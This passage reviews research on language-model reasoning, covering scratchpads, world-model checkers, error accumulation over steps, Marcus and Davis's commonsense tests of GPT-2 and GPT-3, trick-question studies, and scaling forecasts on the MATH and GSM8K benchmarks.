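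1. GPT-3 translates the sentence into a simple command, drop(Mary, apple). It has seen fewer than ten examples of such translations in its prompt.
2. The program looks up who has the apple. It is Daniel, so the sentence contradicts the story.
3. The system discards the sentence and asks GPT-3 for another one.

In 50 stories, the program rejected 53.1% of GPT-3's sentences, and every story needed at least one replacement. The researchers also gave GPT-3 finished stories and asked 200 questions about where an object was. GPT-3 alone answered 29.0% correctly. When GPT-3 only translated the sentences and the program worked out the answers, the score was 100%.

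The perfect score reflects GPT-3's translation more than its reasoning, because the program kept track of the objects. It is still relevant to Marcus's argument, because he had said that nobody could automate the step from a text to a cognitive model, and GPT-3 did so here without further training. The texts were very simple, with sentences like "Mary went to the bedroom".

The second test used more natural stories about families. GPT-3 was too unreliable at writing these, so the researchers trained a smaller model, BART, on such stories and used it to generate the sentences. The program checked, for example, that nobody was married to their own sibling. The researchers then showed people pairs of sentences, one that the program had rejected and one that it had accepted, and people thought the accepted sentence made more sense in about 80% of cases. When the researchers used a neural network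 as the checker instead, people preferred the accepted sentence only 51% to 58% of the time, hardly better than chance.

A more obvious weakness of the program was that someone had to write its rules by hand. Nye and colleagues recommended it for cases where a few facts matter a lot, such as the times in a team's schedule, and not for writing poetry.

### Scratchpads

Nye's other 2021 study, *Show Your Work* (with Andreassen and colleagues), used no checker. It trained language models to write out their working on a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the model adds 9 + 7, writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2 + 5 + 1, writes 8 and carries 0, and finally gives the answer, 86.

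The researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters on sums with one to eight digits and also tested them on sums with nine and ten. Models of every size failed completely on the longer sums when they answered directly. With a scratchpad, larger models did better on these sums than smaller ones. This is a small case of the out-of-distribution generalisation that Bengio wanted, and the researchers achieved it by changing the text the model had to write, without changing the network.

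They also used larger models, with 8 billion to 137 billion parameters, to calculate the values of polynomials and predict the output of short computer programs. For a program, the scratchpad lists each line as it runs, followed by the value of every variable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, examples in the prompt only | 8.8 | 20.1 |
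| Polynomials, with further training | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Artificial programs, examples in the prompt only | 11 | 26.5 |
| Artificial programs, with further training | 20 | 41.5 |
| Human-written programs, 374 training tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Same test, with 17,000 model-written programs added to the training data | 5.1 | 17.3 |

The scratchpad roughly doubled most scores, though the 26.5% depends on the researchers' decision to accept final results given under the wrong variable name, a mistake the model kept making. Under the original rule, the score was close to zero. On human-written programs the scratchpad did worse at first, presumably because 374 tasks were too few to learn how to trace real code. With still more training data it reached 26.6%.

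Writing out the steps, as with 27 × 14, gives a model more computation, keeps earlier results in the text, and lets the model perform more operations one after another. A network with 48 layers performs 48 operations in a row to produce an immediate answer. If it writes 100 tokens first, it runs once for each token, and each run can build on what the earlier runs wrote, so the chain can be about 4,800 operations long. The model can also write a longer scratchpad for a harder problem, and so use more computation on it.

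Writing also has the advantage of being exact. A written digit is either a 1 or a 2, while a value inside a network can be slightly off, and small deviations can grow from one step to the next.

The improvement might instead have come from the worked examples teaching the models more about addition. To test this, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned with a scratchpad and trained them to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never used a scratchpad. So the models needed to write the steps while they solved the problem, which fits the idea that they had been short of computation and memory.

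Models could use scratchpads without a new kind of network or help from a symbolic program when answering. But to learn to follow code, they trained on traces produced by ordinary software. Nye and colleagues suggested that models might later learn to use a scratchpad without such examples, by being rewarded for correct answers. Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models extended the idea in the following years.

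### How errors accumulate

All these methods replace one difficult judgement with many easier ones, and every additional judgement is a chance to go wrong. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the answer depends on all n steps, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
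| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that answers 95% of quick questions correctly would seem very good at them, but it would fail at four in ten problems that took ten such steps. Splitting a step in two therefore helps only if the halves are considerably easier. If a step is 90% reliable, each half must be more than about 95% reliable, since 0.95² is roughly 0.90.

The researchers knew that errors could accumulate over many steps. Polu and Sutskever noted that Metamath's very small steps made proofs longer and created more chances for error. Stuhlmüller warned that even a low rate of inappropriate actions could cascade when a program took many actions in a row. In the puzzle with the boxes, a network that answers questions about 6 moves correctly 99% of the time would get 98% of questions about 13 moves right, because each requires answering two 6-move questions. Its accuracy would fall to 96%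 at 27 moves and 92% at 55. Christiano and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy at each further level of splitting.

Nye's family stories show the same effect in text. The system wrote all but the first sentence of each story. The table gives the percentage of sentences and of whole stories in which the world model found no contradiction.

| System | Sentences | Whole stories |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 71.9 | 36.4 |
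| Network with world model | 96.3 | 93.5 |

The stories had at most four sentences. If each of three new sentences had a 71.9% chance of being consistent, the whole story would be consistent 37% of the time (0.719³), which almost exactly matches the observed rate.

The results in the second row of the table counter the objection. When the program rejected a sentence, the network could try again up to ten times, and nearly all the resulting stories were consistent. The figures are somewhat inflated because the same program both picked the sentences and counted the errors, but the people who compared the sentences mostly agreed with the program.

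Checking helps so much because it stops an error before later steps depend on it. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each 95% reliable. Without checking, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time. With a perfect checker and one retry per step, each step fails only 0.25% of the time, and the chain succeeds about 98% of the time. A checker that catches only 80% of wrong steps, but never rejects a right one, still raises the chain's success rate to about 90% if the model keeps trying until each step passes.

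These calculations assume that a second try's chance of being right is independent of the first. But a model that gives 98 nearly all the probability as the answer to 27 × 4 will almost always write 98 again, and the checker can only reject it. GPT-f illustrates this, since it left more than 40% of theorems unproved after 32 attempts at each.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad preserves intermediate results but does not ensure that one follows from another. Metamath's rules and the layout of a simple story can supply such a check, but there is no similar program for the transit system. Christiano and colleagues could build some checks into the way they split a problem. To find the shortest route through a network of points, their program obtained two suggestions for the first stop, discarded any not directly connected to the start, and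 kept the one that seemed closer to the destination. For questions without such simple tests, the checker would have to be a person or another trained model, such as the verifiers that OpenAI introduced for school maths problems in 2021.

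## Did GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail for lack of deliberation or lack of understanding?

Building slow reasoning from fast judgements works only if the fast judgements are mostly right. Marcus thought language models' judgements were not, and he collected examples of their mistakes to show it. Such mistakes became the usual evidence that neural networks lacked something, but the mistakes alone don't show what. A model may get a question wrong because it answers without reasoning through it, or because it doesn't understand what the words refer to. Extra reasoning steps should help a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

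### What Marcus found in GPT-2

Marcus began his January 2020 essay in The Gradient with GPT-2's strengths. The model wrote grammatical sentences, stuck to its topic and characters, and handled typing errors well. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it matched Rome with Italian and Shanghai with Mandarin, although nobody had given it a list of cities and languages.

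GPT-2 did much worse when Marcus tried less famous places. In its completions, someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole, someone from Hamburg spoke English, and people from Cleveland and Trenton spoke Spanish. Of the five places, only Figueres, in Spain, got the language he expected. The answers also changed from one run to the next. Marcus told GPT-2 that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi was in Greece, then asked for the man's most likely language. Three runs gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". GPT-2 reliably produced the name of a language, but often the wrong one.

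When Marcus first published the wrong totals for trophies and cookies, LeCun said the errors were peculiar to numbers, which the network had not been specifically trained on. Marcus responded with prompts about objects, places and causes. In one, a person left their keys in a pub and went home, and GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England".

He concluded that GPT-2 had no real sense of time, place or causality, and he compared its apparent understanding to that of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that mostly matched keywords. He also saw GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's view that the mind learns nearly everything from experience, because the model started with almost no built-in knowledge and was trained on an enormous amount of text. In his opinion, the experiment had so far failed.

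Most adults can tell without effort or reasoning that two trophies and one more make three, or that a man from Greece probably speaks Greek. If GPT-2 lacked the abilities people use to answer these questions, it lacked part of System 1.

Some of these answers may not be mistakes, because Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginning of a text, and the most likely continuation is not always the correct answer to a question. Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, defended "Spanish" for Trenton because Americans writing in English don't usually mention that they speak fluent English. When he changed the prompt to ask for the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, a later version of GPT-3 gave "English". This defence works for Trenton but not for Mykonos, where nobody would expect Creole.

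### The 157 tests of GPT-3

Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran about 80 prompts for them, nearly all at two settings. One setting always took the most likely next token, and the other chose among the likelier tokens with some randomness. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs. Marcus and Davis judged 71 of the continuations successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed.

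GPT-3's 45% success rate in these totals doesn't measure how often it showed common sense in general, because Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult. They then tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every one that the game continued sensibly, without recording how many they dropped. Suppose they wrote 400 prompts and the game handled 320. If GPT-3 succeeded on half of the remaining 80, its score would be 50%, but if it could also handle the 320, its success rate on all 400 would be 90%. Marcus and Davis called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the prompts as a benchmark.

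The most famous example in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article by Marcus and Davis for MIT Technology Review, is about grape juice. In the prompt, "you" pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis explained that GPT-3 wrote this because similar words often follow phrases like "so you drink it". They wrote that an intelligent agent would have considered whether the mixture was safe.

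Their full list of runs supports this explanation better than the article did, because they had tried the same story with three other substances:

| Added to the cranberry juice | Most likely token each time | Some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | You are in hospital | It tastes OK |
| Suntan lotion | You are in hospital | It tastes rather funny |
| Lubricant | You are in hospital | The first sip is OK |
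| Grape juice | You are dead | It tastes a little funny, and your brother gives you a look |

At the first setting, the drinker came to harm whatever was in the glass, but died only after drinking grape juice. At the second setting, the drinker was all right even after drinking bleach. The outcome seems to have depended much more on the kind of story and the setting than on the substance. Marcus and Davis counted the three hospital endings as successes, but GPT-3 would probably have written a hospital ending for almost any drink, so those endings are poor evidence that it had learned bleach is dangerous.

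GPT-3 did choose the right answer, "safe", when Marcus and Davis turned the story into a multiple-choice question. They first explained that some of the actions in the questions had serious consequences and others were fine, then told the story and offered two options, a dangerous mixture and a safe one. An optimist could say, much as Gwern did about samples in general, that GPT-3 had the knowledge and the first prompt hadn't brought it out. Marcus and Davis replied that this is little use to anyone who can't tell in advance which wording will work.

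One right answer to a question with two options isn't enough evidence, since guessing would be right half the time. Asking the same question about bleach would be more informative. If a model called the bleach dangerous and the grape juice safe without writing any intermediate steps, it would know the difference, and neither missing knowledge nor missing deliberation would explain its mistake in the story.

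Critics of the tests argued that in many of the failures GPT-3 was continuing a story, and that some of the stories were so odd that no continuation could count as correct. In one, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup using their eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the premise was already unrealistic. They also failed an ending in which a brother looks concerned, because he had no reason to, although a novelist could easily supply one. Even the ending "You are now dead" is less absurd as fiction, since a writer who mentions a careless addition to a drink and then a lost sense of smell is usually setting up a poisoning.

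The objection has its limits. At both settings, GPT-3 suggested drying out a sack of flour that had been soaked in the rain. When a dining table was too wide for a doorway, its solution at one setting was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. That would be strange in any realistic story, and it wouldn't widen the doorway. At the other setting, GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis accepted.

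Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and knows the world only from books. The comparison combines two explanations for GPT-3's mistakes. One is that GPT-3 plays along with the prompt, as an actor in a poisoning scene pretends to die after drinking grape juice without believing it is poisonous. A tester can change this by writing a different prompt. The other is that GPT-3 knows the world only through text, which a different prompt wouldn't change.

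### The same prompts in later models

People started trying Marcus's GPT-2 prompts on GPT-3 almost as soon as they could use it. One user presented them as questions to Stephen Hawking. Writing as Hawking, GPT-3 correctly answered that a dropped anvil would crush a foot and that drinking hydrochloric acid was fatal, but said that three plates with one cookie each held eight cookies. It then also wrote the user's next line, which corrected the total to three. GPT-3 could clearly produce a better answer than eight, but someone who didn't already know the total would have had trouble telling which line to believe.

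In 2022 Alexander repeated the exercise with a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. It now correctly counted three trophies and four cookies, but it still gave a third of a litre as the amount left in a broken bottle that had lost all its water. Of six published GPT-3 failures, it got four right, and he gave it half a point for a fifth. He expected the pattern to continue, so that critics would list mistakes, the next model would get most of them right, and the critics would find new ones. He admitted that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because somebody could keep repairing ELIZA's most embarrassing faults without giving it any understanding.

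Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded in June by rerunning the whole set. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers out of 80, so the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. The new version wrote far fewer bizarre endings and kept to the subject, but it got some things wrong that the old one had got right. When two of six frogs leave a log and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five. Another prompt was a story about someone whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. The old version had placed the birth in Barcelona at one setting and in Tokyo at the other, while the new version placed it on an aeroplane.

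Davis and Marcus also pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts that GPT-3 had failed before, so he could find improvement but not decline. This matters because answers vary from run to run. If a model has an even chance on each of six prompts and happens to fail them all, the same model will answer three of them correctly on average when run again. Alexander's 4.5 is better than that, but six prompts are too few to rule out chance.

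The rise from 45% to 50% is also an unreliable measure of progress. With 157 runs in one year and 80 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points either way, so the real change could have been a small decline or a large improvement. The marking was strict. In one answer, a diner without a spoon sensibly asked the waiter for one, but the answer failed because it then suggested a fork or a straw as an alternative. GPT-3's new answer that the grape juice "will probably be fine", though not very tasty, counted as flawed. OpenAI had also trained the newer model further to follow instructions, which would help with the confusion between stories and questions that critics had complained about, so these comparisons can't show how much size alone contributed.

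In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, his reply to Alexander, Marcus accepted that any given prompt was now more likely to get a correct answer. But he thought the underlying problem was a lack of cognitive models of the world, and he saw no reason to think it had gone away. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

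He also raised the possibility that some of his prompts had ended up in the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. Alexander had tried to guard against this by inventing a similar prompt for each of Marcus's, and he found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. In 2023 *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. A commenter on the post thought the prompts had surely reached GPT-4 through ordinary web pages, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had picked them out, and suggested testing it on varied versions. A famous prompt therefore becomes a weaker test with each new model, especially because people who discuss it online usually explain the right answer.

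The June 2022 run appears to be the last published repeat of the full set, so there is no comparable score for the models of 2025 and 2026. The argument continued with new examples. In January 2025 Marcus, in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, described some of Davis's tests on a newer OpenAI model. The model had an astronaut on the far side of the moon looking at the Earth and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. Marcus accepted that developers could fix any single example, but more kept turning up. The following month, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) revisited his 2020 list of problems in arguing that his claims about AI kept going out of date. Both can be right about the record, but counting solved and unsolved examples doesn't show why a model failed on the unsolved ones.

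### Two things a network could lack

Kahneman distinguished a lack of deliberation from a lack of understanding more clearly than many of the researchers who borrowed his terms. In January 2020 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that deep learning was "more like a system one product" and could not reason. He added that it also had no causality and no way to represent meaning, which he considered very important. Bengio's keynote had already made the point about reasoning, and people who wanted to add a System 2 to neural networks tended to concentrate on it. The lack of causality and meaning is a separate problem, because in Kahneman's account human System 1 already has a model of the world. A thirsty person, for example, doesn't stop to reason that grape juice is harmless. On this view, neural networks lacked a System 2 and also had a defective System 1.

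Kahneman's example was machine translation, which he thought worked very well even though the programs "really don't know what they're talking about". He expected a machine to need some form of perception, though perhaps not a body, to connect words with the world. He agreed with Marcus that children need only two or three examples where networks needed a great many, and he expected neural networks to reach a limit.

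Kahneman described the ability to anticipate what will happen as the key form of understanding the world, one that animals have even though they can't explain anything. He also said that deep learning anticipates what will happen. If so, it should have at least some of the understanding he denied it. He could reply that a language model anticipates words, while an animal anticipates events. But in cases like the trophies, a model can reliably predict the right word only by anticipating the event, so Kahneman's distinction does little to settle the dispute between Sutskever and Marcus.

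Booch and colleagues also thought that machine learning lacked parts of System 1, and they described how System 2 depends on those parts. When there are too many possibilities to search, System 1 suggests which ones to consider, and its rough causal knowledge supports the slower reasoning. So a person with a poor System 1 would also deliberate badly. If GPT-3 did not understand that grape juice is a drink, extra reasoning steps might only have produced a longer explanation for its mistaken conclusion that the drinker died.

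The well-known failures can be sorted by what a person would need to get them right:

| Question | Wrong answer | What a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five (GPT-2) | An answer that comes to mind at once |
| The language of a man from Delphi, in Greece | Latin (GPT-2, in one of three runs) | Common knowledge |
| Cranberry juice with a little grape juice | Death (GPT-3, 2020) | Common knowledge |
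| Six frogs, of which two leave, and three more join | Five (GPT-3, 2022) | Two easy steps |
| The date of a photograph showing Klimt, who died in 1918, and Warhol, who was born in 1928 | No earlier than 1928 (GPT-3, 2022) | Comparing two dates and noticing that the photograph can't be genuine |
| A bat and a ball that cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more | 10 cents for the ball (GPT-3) | Checking the first answer that comes to mind |

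The first three, which include Marcus's best-known examples, are System 1 failures by Kahneman's definitions. The other three look more like missing deliberation, as do GPT-3's mistakes with long sums. People who cited them all as evidence of a missing System 2 were conflating two diagnoses.

This sorting depends on how people think, however, and different things may be easy for a language model, so it is better to test the model itself. Keeping count of the objects in a story takes a person no effort but may take a network several operations in a row. GPT-3 could also immediately recall obscure facts that most people would have to look up.

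### Does the error disappear when the model works in steps?

If a model makes a mistake because it has no chance to deliberate, the mistake should disappear when the model can write out its working first. If the mistake persists, the model more likely lacks knowledge or understanding. The test needs a control because an instruction to reason also signals that the text is a problem to solve rather than a story to continue. The control is a prompt that gives the same signal but asks for an immediate answer.

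| What corrects the error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing out steps, but not a clearer question alone | Missing deliberation |
| A clearer question alone | The original prompt didn't bring out what the model knew |
| Neither | Missing knowledge or understanding |

By this test, the grape juice answer may belong in the second row, since a clearer question got the right answer without any steps. The reservation about one correct choice out of two still applies.

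Researchers had found that GPT-3 did much better on some well-known sets of problems when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Marcus was suspicious and asked Davis to look into it. Davis tested the prompt in 2022 and got GPT-3 to fail on his first attempt. He told it that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when the cow would be alive again, adding "Let's think step by step" at the end. GPT-3 reasoned that the cow must first be buried, which takes a few hours, and that a new cow must then be born, which takes nine months. It concluded that the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

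This answer has the form of deliberation, but it is wrong because it misses the basic fact that dead cows stay dead. It is the best single example for the view that GPT-3 lacked understanding. But the question misleadingly assumes that the cow will come back to life, and the instruction to go step by step encourages the model to work towards a date instead of questioning that assumption. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, described his published examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and noted that some of GPT-3's answers about cows were correct or acceptable. A more systematic study was needed to tell whether GPT-3 lacked the facts or failed to use them.

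### Questions with tempting wrong answers

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, carried out such a study. They gave trick questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from the original GPT of 2018 to GPT-4. Psychologists use these questions to find out whether people stop to think, because each has a tempting wrong answer. The researchers wrote 150 new versions of three classic puzzles, so that the models couldn't simply have memorised the solutions:

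- The bat and the ball. In one of the new versions, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together and the food processor costs $40 more. It is tempting to subtract and say that the rice cooker costs $160, but it costs $80.
- Machines and widgets. If two cleaners take two hours to clean two rooms, five cleaners take two hours to clean five rooms, not five.
- Lily pads. If a patch doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, it covers half the lake after 47 days, not 24.

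The table shows the percentage of each type of answer. "GPT-3" is text-davinci-003, the last version before ChatGPT.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, told not to explain | 88 | 10 | 2 |

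GPT-2 is missing from the table because it mostly failed in a different way. When asked how long a growing colony would take to reach half its final size, its largest version replied that the colony would take 60 days to double. The original GPT answered "a lot". These early models and the smallest versions of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5% of the time. The share rose to 21% in a medium-sized version of GPT-3 and to between 70% and 90% in the largest. A model has to understand a question fairly well before it can fall for the trick in it. So on these puzzles at least, GPT-2 failed because it didn't understand the question, while GPT-3 usually understood enough to make the mistake a hasty person makes.

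The instruction to use algebra tests whether GPT-3 failed for lack of deliberation. With it, GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning every time, and the tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%. But fewer than half of the tempting answers that disappeared were replaced by correct ones. Most of the rest were replaced by new mistakes, because GPT-3 chose a bad method or carried it out badly. Deliberation helped GPT-3 avoid the tempting answer but did not make it good at solving the problem. The wording of the instruction also mattered. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used "Let's think step by step" instead, and GPT-3 still gave the tempting answer 71% of the time.

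When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the misleading part of each puzzle, GPT-3 answered 86% to 100% correctly, depending on the type of puzzle. This shows that it could follow the questions and do easy sums. It may still have been too bad at maths to solve the original puzzles, since a puzzle about a rice cooker is much simpler without the words "more than".

Hagendorff and colleagues dealt with this by adding 50 questions that need no maths but contain a false assumption. One asks where on their bodies whales have their gills, and GPT-3 placed them on the sides of their heads, just behind the blowholes. In the published study, GPT-3 accepted the false assumption in 72% of these questions and identified it in 18%. The researchers counted an answer towards the 72% only if GPT-3 correctly answered a separate question about the relevant fact, so in all of these cases it had the knowledge and didn't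 use it. When the prompt told it to think carefully and look for invalid assumptions, it identified the false assumption in 54% of the questions.

Davis's question about the cow is much like these. GPT-3 may well have encoded the fact that dead cows stay dead and still have answered as if they didn't. Marcus would not have found that reassuring, because a model that uses its knowledge only when warned about a trap does not have much of a world model. But failing to use knowledge is a different defect from lacking it. The warning was also a strong hint, so the improvement to 54% is weaker evidence that GPT-3 lacked deliberation than the same improvement after a neutral instruction to reason would have been.

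The results for ChatGPT complicate the diagnosis further. Both versions usually wrote out their reasoning, but they could solve most of the puzzles without doing so. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation, GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 88% (the first figure comes from a second set of runs), and GPT-3.5's didn't change significantly. Hagendorff and colleagues compared this to the intuition that people develop through practice. An improved System 1 can therefore eliminate errors that deliberation would also have prevented.

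GPT-3 could learn some of this skill from examples in its prompt. After two solved examples, it got 92% of the cleaner puzzles right, up from 2%. It reached 92% on the lily pads after seven examples and 78% on the bat and ball after thirty. Each type has a short rule that gives the answer, such as repeating the number of hours or subtracting one from the number of days, so GPT-3 may have learned the rule without understanding why it works. ChatGPT may have done the same on a larger scale, since the web has many explanations of the original puzzles. A model that had memorised the method could still solve puzzles with new numbers and objects, where a memorised answer would be wrong.

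Hagendorff and colleagues attributed GPT-3's mistakes to a process like System 1 with more certainty than their evidence supports. They argued that a language model cannot deliberate internally, so any tempting wrong answer must come from such a process. That conclusion follows from their description of the models, not from the models' answers. A large network performs dozens of operations in a row before it produces a token, and nobody had ruled out that some of them were steps of reasoning.

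*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) also casts doubt on how human the mistakes were. It found that most wrong answers to its problems did not come from a known human bias. Even GPT-3.5, the model with the most human-like mistakes, made them in only 21.7% of cases. The higher figure of 80% in the table is for the older GPT-3. In Hagendorff's study, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 gave the tempting answer 15% of the time, and more of its mistakes were of other kinds. The strong resemblance to a hasty person may have been limited to a few models that were large enough to understand a trick question but not yet trained to work through it.

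## Forecasts that larger models alone would not learn to reason, and how they fared

Sutskever and Gwern expected larger models to learn to reason. In 2021, two research groups estimated how large a model would have to be to reach a target score on maths problems, and both arrived at sizes far beyond anything a company could build. Real models passed both target scores before the end of 2022.

### Competition problems

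*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver has to find how many different pairs he can choose. He can take two yellow marbles or two of different colours, which makes 1 + 6 = 7 pairs. Every problem has a single exact answer, so a program can mark the answers.

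Six university students tried 20 of the problems in an hour, without a calculator. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 (90%). The language models did far worse:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
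| GPT-3, examples in the prompt only | 13 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3, trained on MATH | 13 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3, examples in the prompt only | 175 | 5.2 |

The GPT-2 models kept up with the much larger GPT-3 because the researchers had first trained them on 23 gigabytes of maths exercises, a step that OpenAI's interface did not allow for GPT-3. They estimated that this training helped the smallest GPT-2 model about as much as making it 130 times larger would have.

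To find out what it would take to reach 40%, Hendrycks and colleagues used a log-linear extrapolation, which assumes that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. The calculation is easy to reproduce from the GPT-2 scores:

- Accuracy rose by 1.5 points while size grew 15-fold, which is 1.18 tenfold increases (log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18). Each tenfold increase therefore added about 1.3 points.
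- Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases.
- Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, that makes roughly 10³⁵.

Such a model would be more than half a trillion trillion times the size of GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger models and budgets would not be enough, and that researchers would need new algorithms.

The exponent is much less certain than it looks. With 5,000 test problems, chance alone could have shifted the 1.5-point difference by almost a point either way, which would put the estimate anywhere from about 10²⁵ to 10⁷⁹ parameters. The two GPT-3 models that had only examples in their prompts give an estimate of 10²⁹. All these models would be far too large to build. The estimate depends even more on the assumption that each tenfold increase in size adds a constant amount to the score. If each increase instead multiplied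 the score by a constant factor, 40% would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ parameters, which is still two million times the size of GPT-3 but more than 10¹⁷ times smaller than the published estimate. Four scores between 5% and 7% aren't enough to show which assumption is right.

One reason to expect a curve is that errors accumulate over the steps of a problem. On a six-step problem, raising the reliability of each step from 60% to 86% would raise the score from about 5% to 40%, so a model with a very low score can be closer to a respectable score than it seems.

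Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 would do better if it wrote out a full solution before answering, but its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes led the rest of the solution astray. The individual steps were certainly unreliable. When a GPT-2 with 0.7 billion parameters was given a correct solution without the final answer, it got only about 40% of the answers right, although some of those answers did not follow immediately from the preceding line.

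### School problems and a trained verifier

Seven months later, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, found the opposite with easier problems. The team paid people to write GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 math word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. In one, a kennel has 3 German shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and 2 bulldogs, which each eat 3 kilograms. The dogs need 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day, so the correct answer for a week is 147. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, trained on such problems, multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7, added the results and answered 49.

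The arithmetic in that answer is correct because the models could use a calculator whenever they wrote a calculation in the right format, but the model multiplied the wrong quantities. It solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and only 5.2% when the researchers trained it to answer directly. Written steps had not helped GPT-2, probably because it was smaller, had no calculator and faced much harder problems, so too few of its steps were right.

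Cobbe and colleagues made their own log-linear extrapolation, which they called naive. It suggested that a model trained in the ordinary way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. That is about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3. They used the figure as an argument for trying something else, a second model that checks the first one's work. They called it a verifier and trained it in three stages:

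1. They trained one model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with written solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data, because with more training the generator's solutions became too similar to one another.
2. The generator wrote 100 new solutions to each of these problems. Each solution counted as right or wrong according to its final answer alone.
3. The verifier learned from these roughly 750,000 labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution was right.

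For a new problem, the generator writes 100 candidate solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system gives the answer from the highest-scoring solution. On the kennel problem, the 6-billion-parameter system chose a solution whose answer was 147.

With a generator and a verifier of 6 billion parameters each, the system did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that wrote a single solution, so Cobbe and colleagues compared the verifier's benefit to that of a 30-fold increase in model size. But the smaller system used roughly seven times as much computation, because writing and scoring 100 solutions takes about 200 runs through a 6-billion-parameter model for every token in a solution, compared with one run through the large model. It used that computation to consider alternatives, which is closer to what a person does with a hard problem. The best version scored 55% on a set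 of problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, according to OpenAI.

Results improved with more candidates up to about 400, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues thought that a longer search was more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand is wrong but the verifier scores it above every correct one. The chance of drawing at least one such candidate is about 10% with 100 candidates, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200. Letting several of the highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer can reduce the problem, because a single high-scoring mistake is then outvoted.

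GPT-f's proof checker accepted only valid steps. The GSM8K verifier, however, was a language model that had learned what right answers tend to look like, and its training data included solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The verifier also worked surprisingly well when it was much smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that it often relied on rough clues instead of checking the logic.

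### Fifty per cent in June 2022

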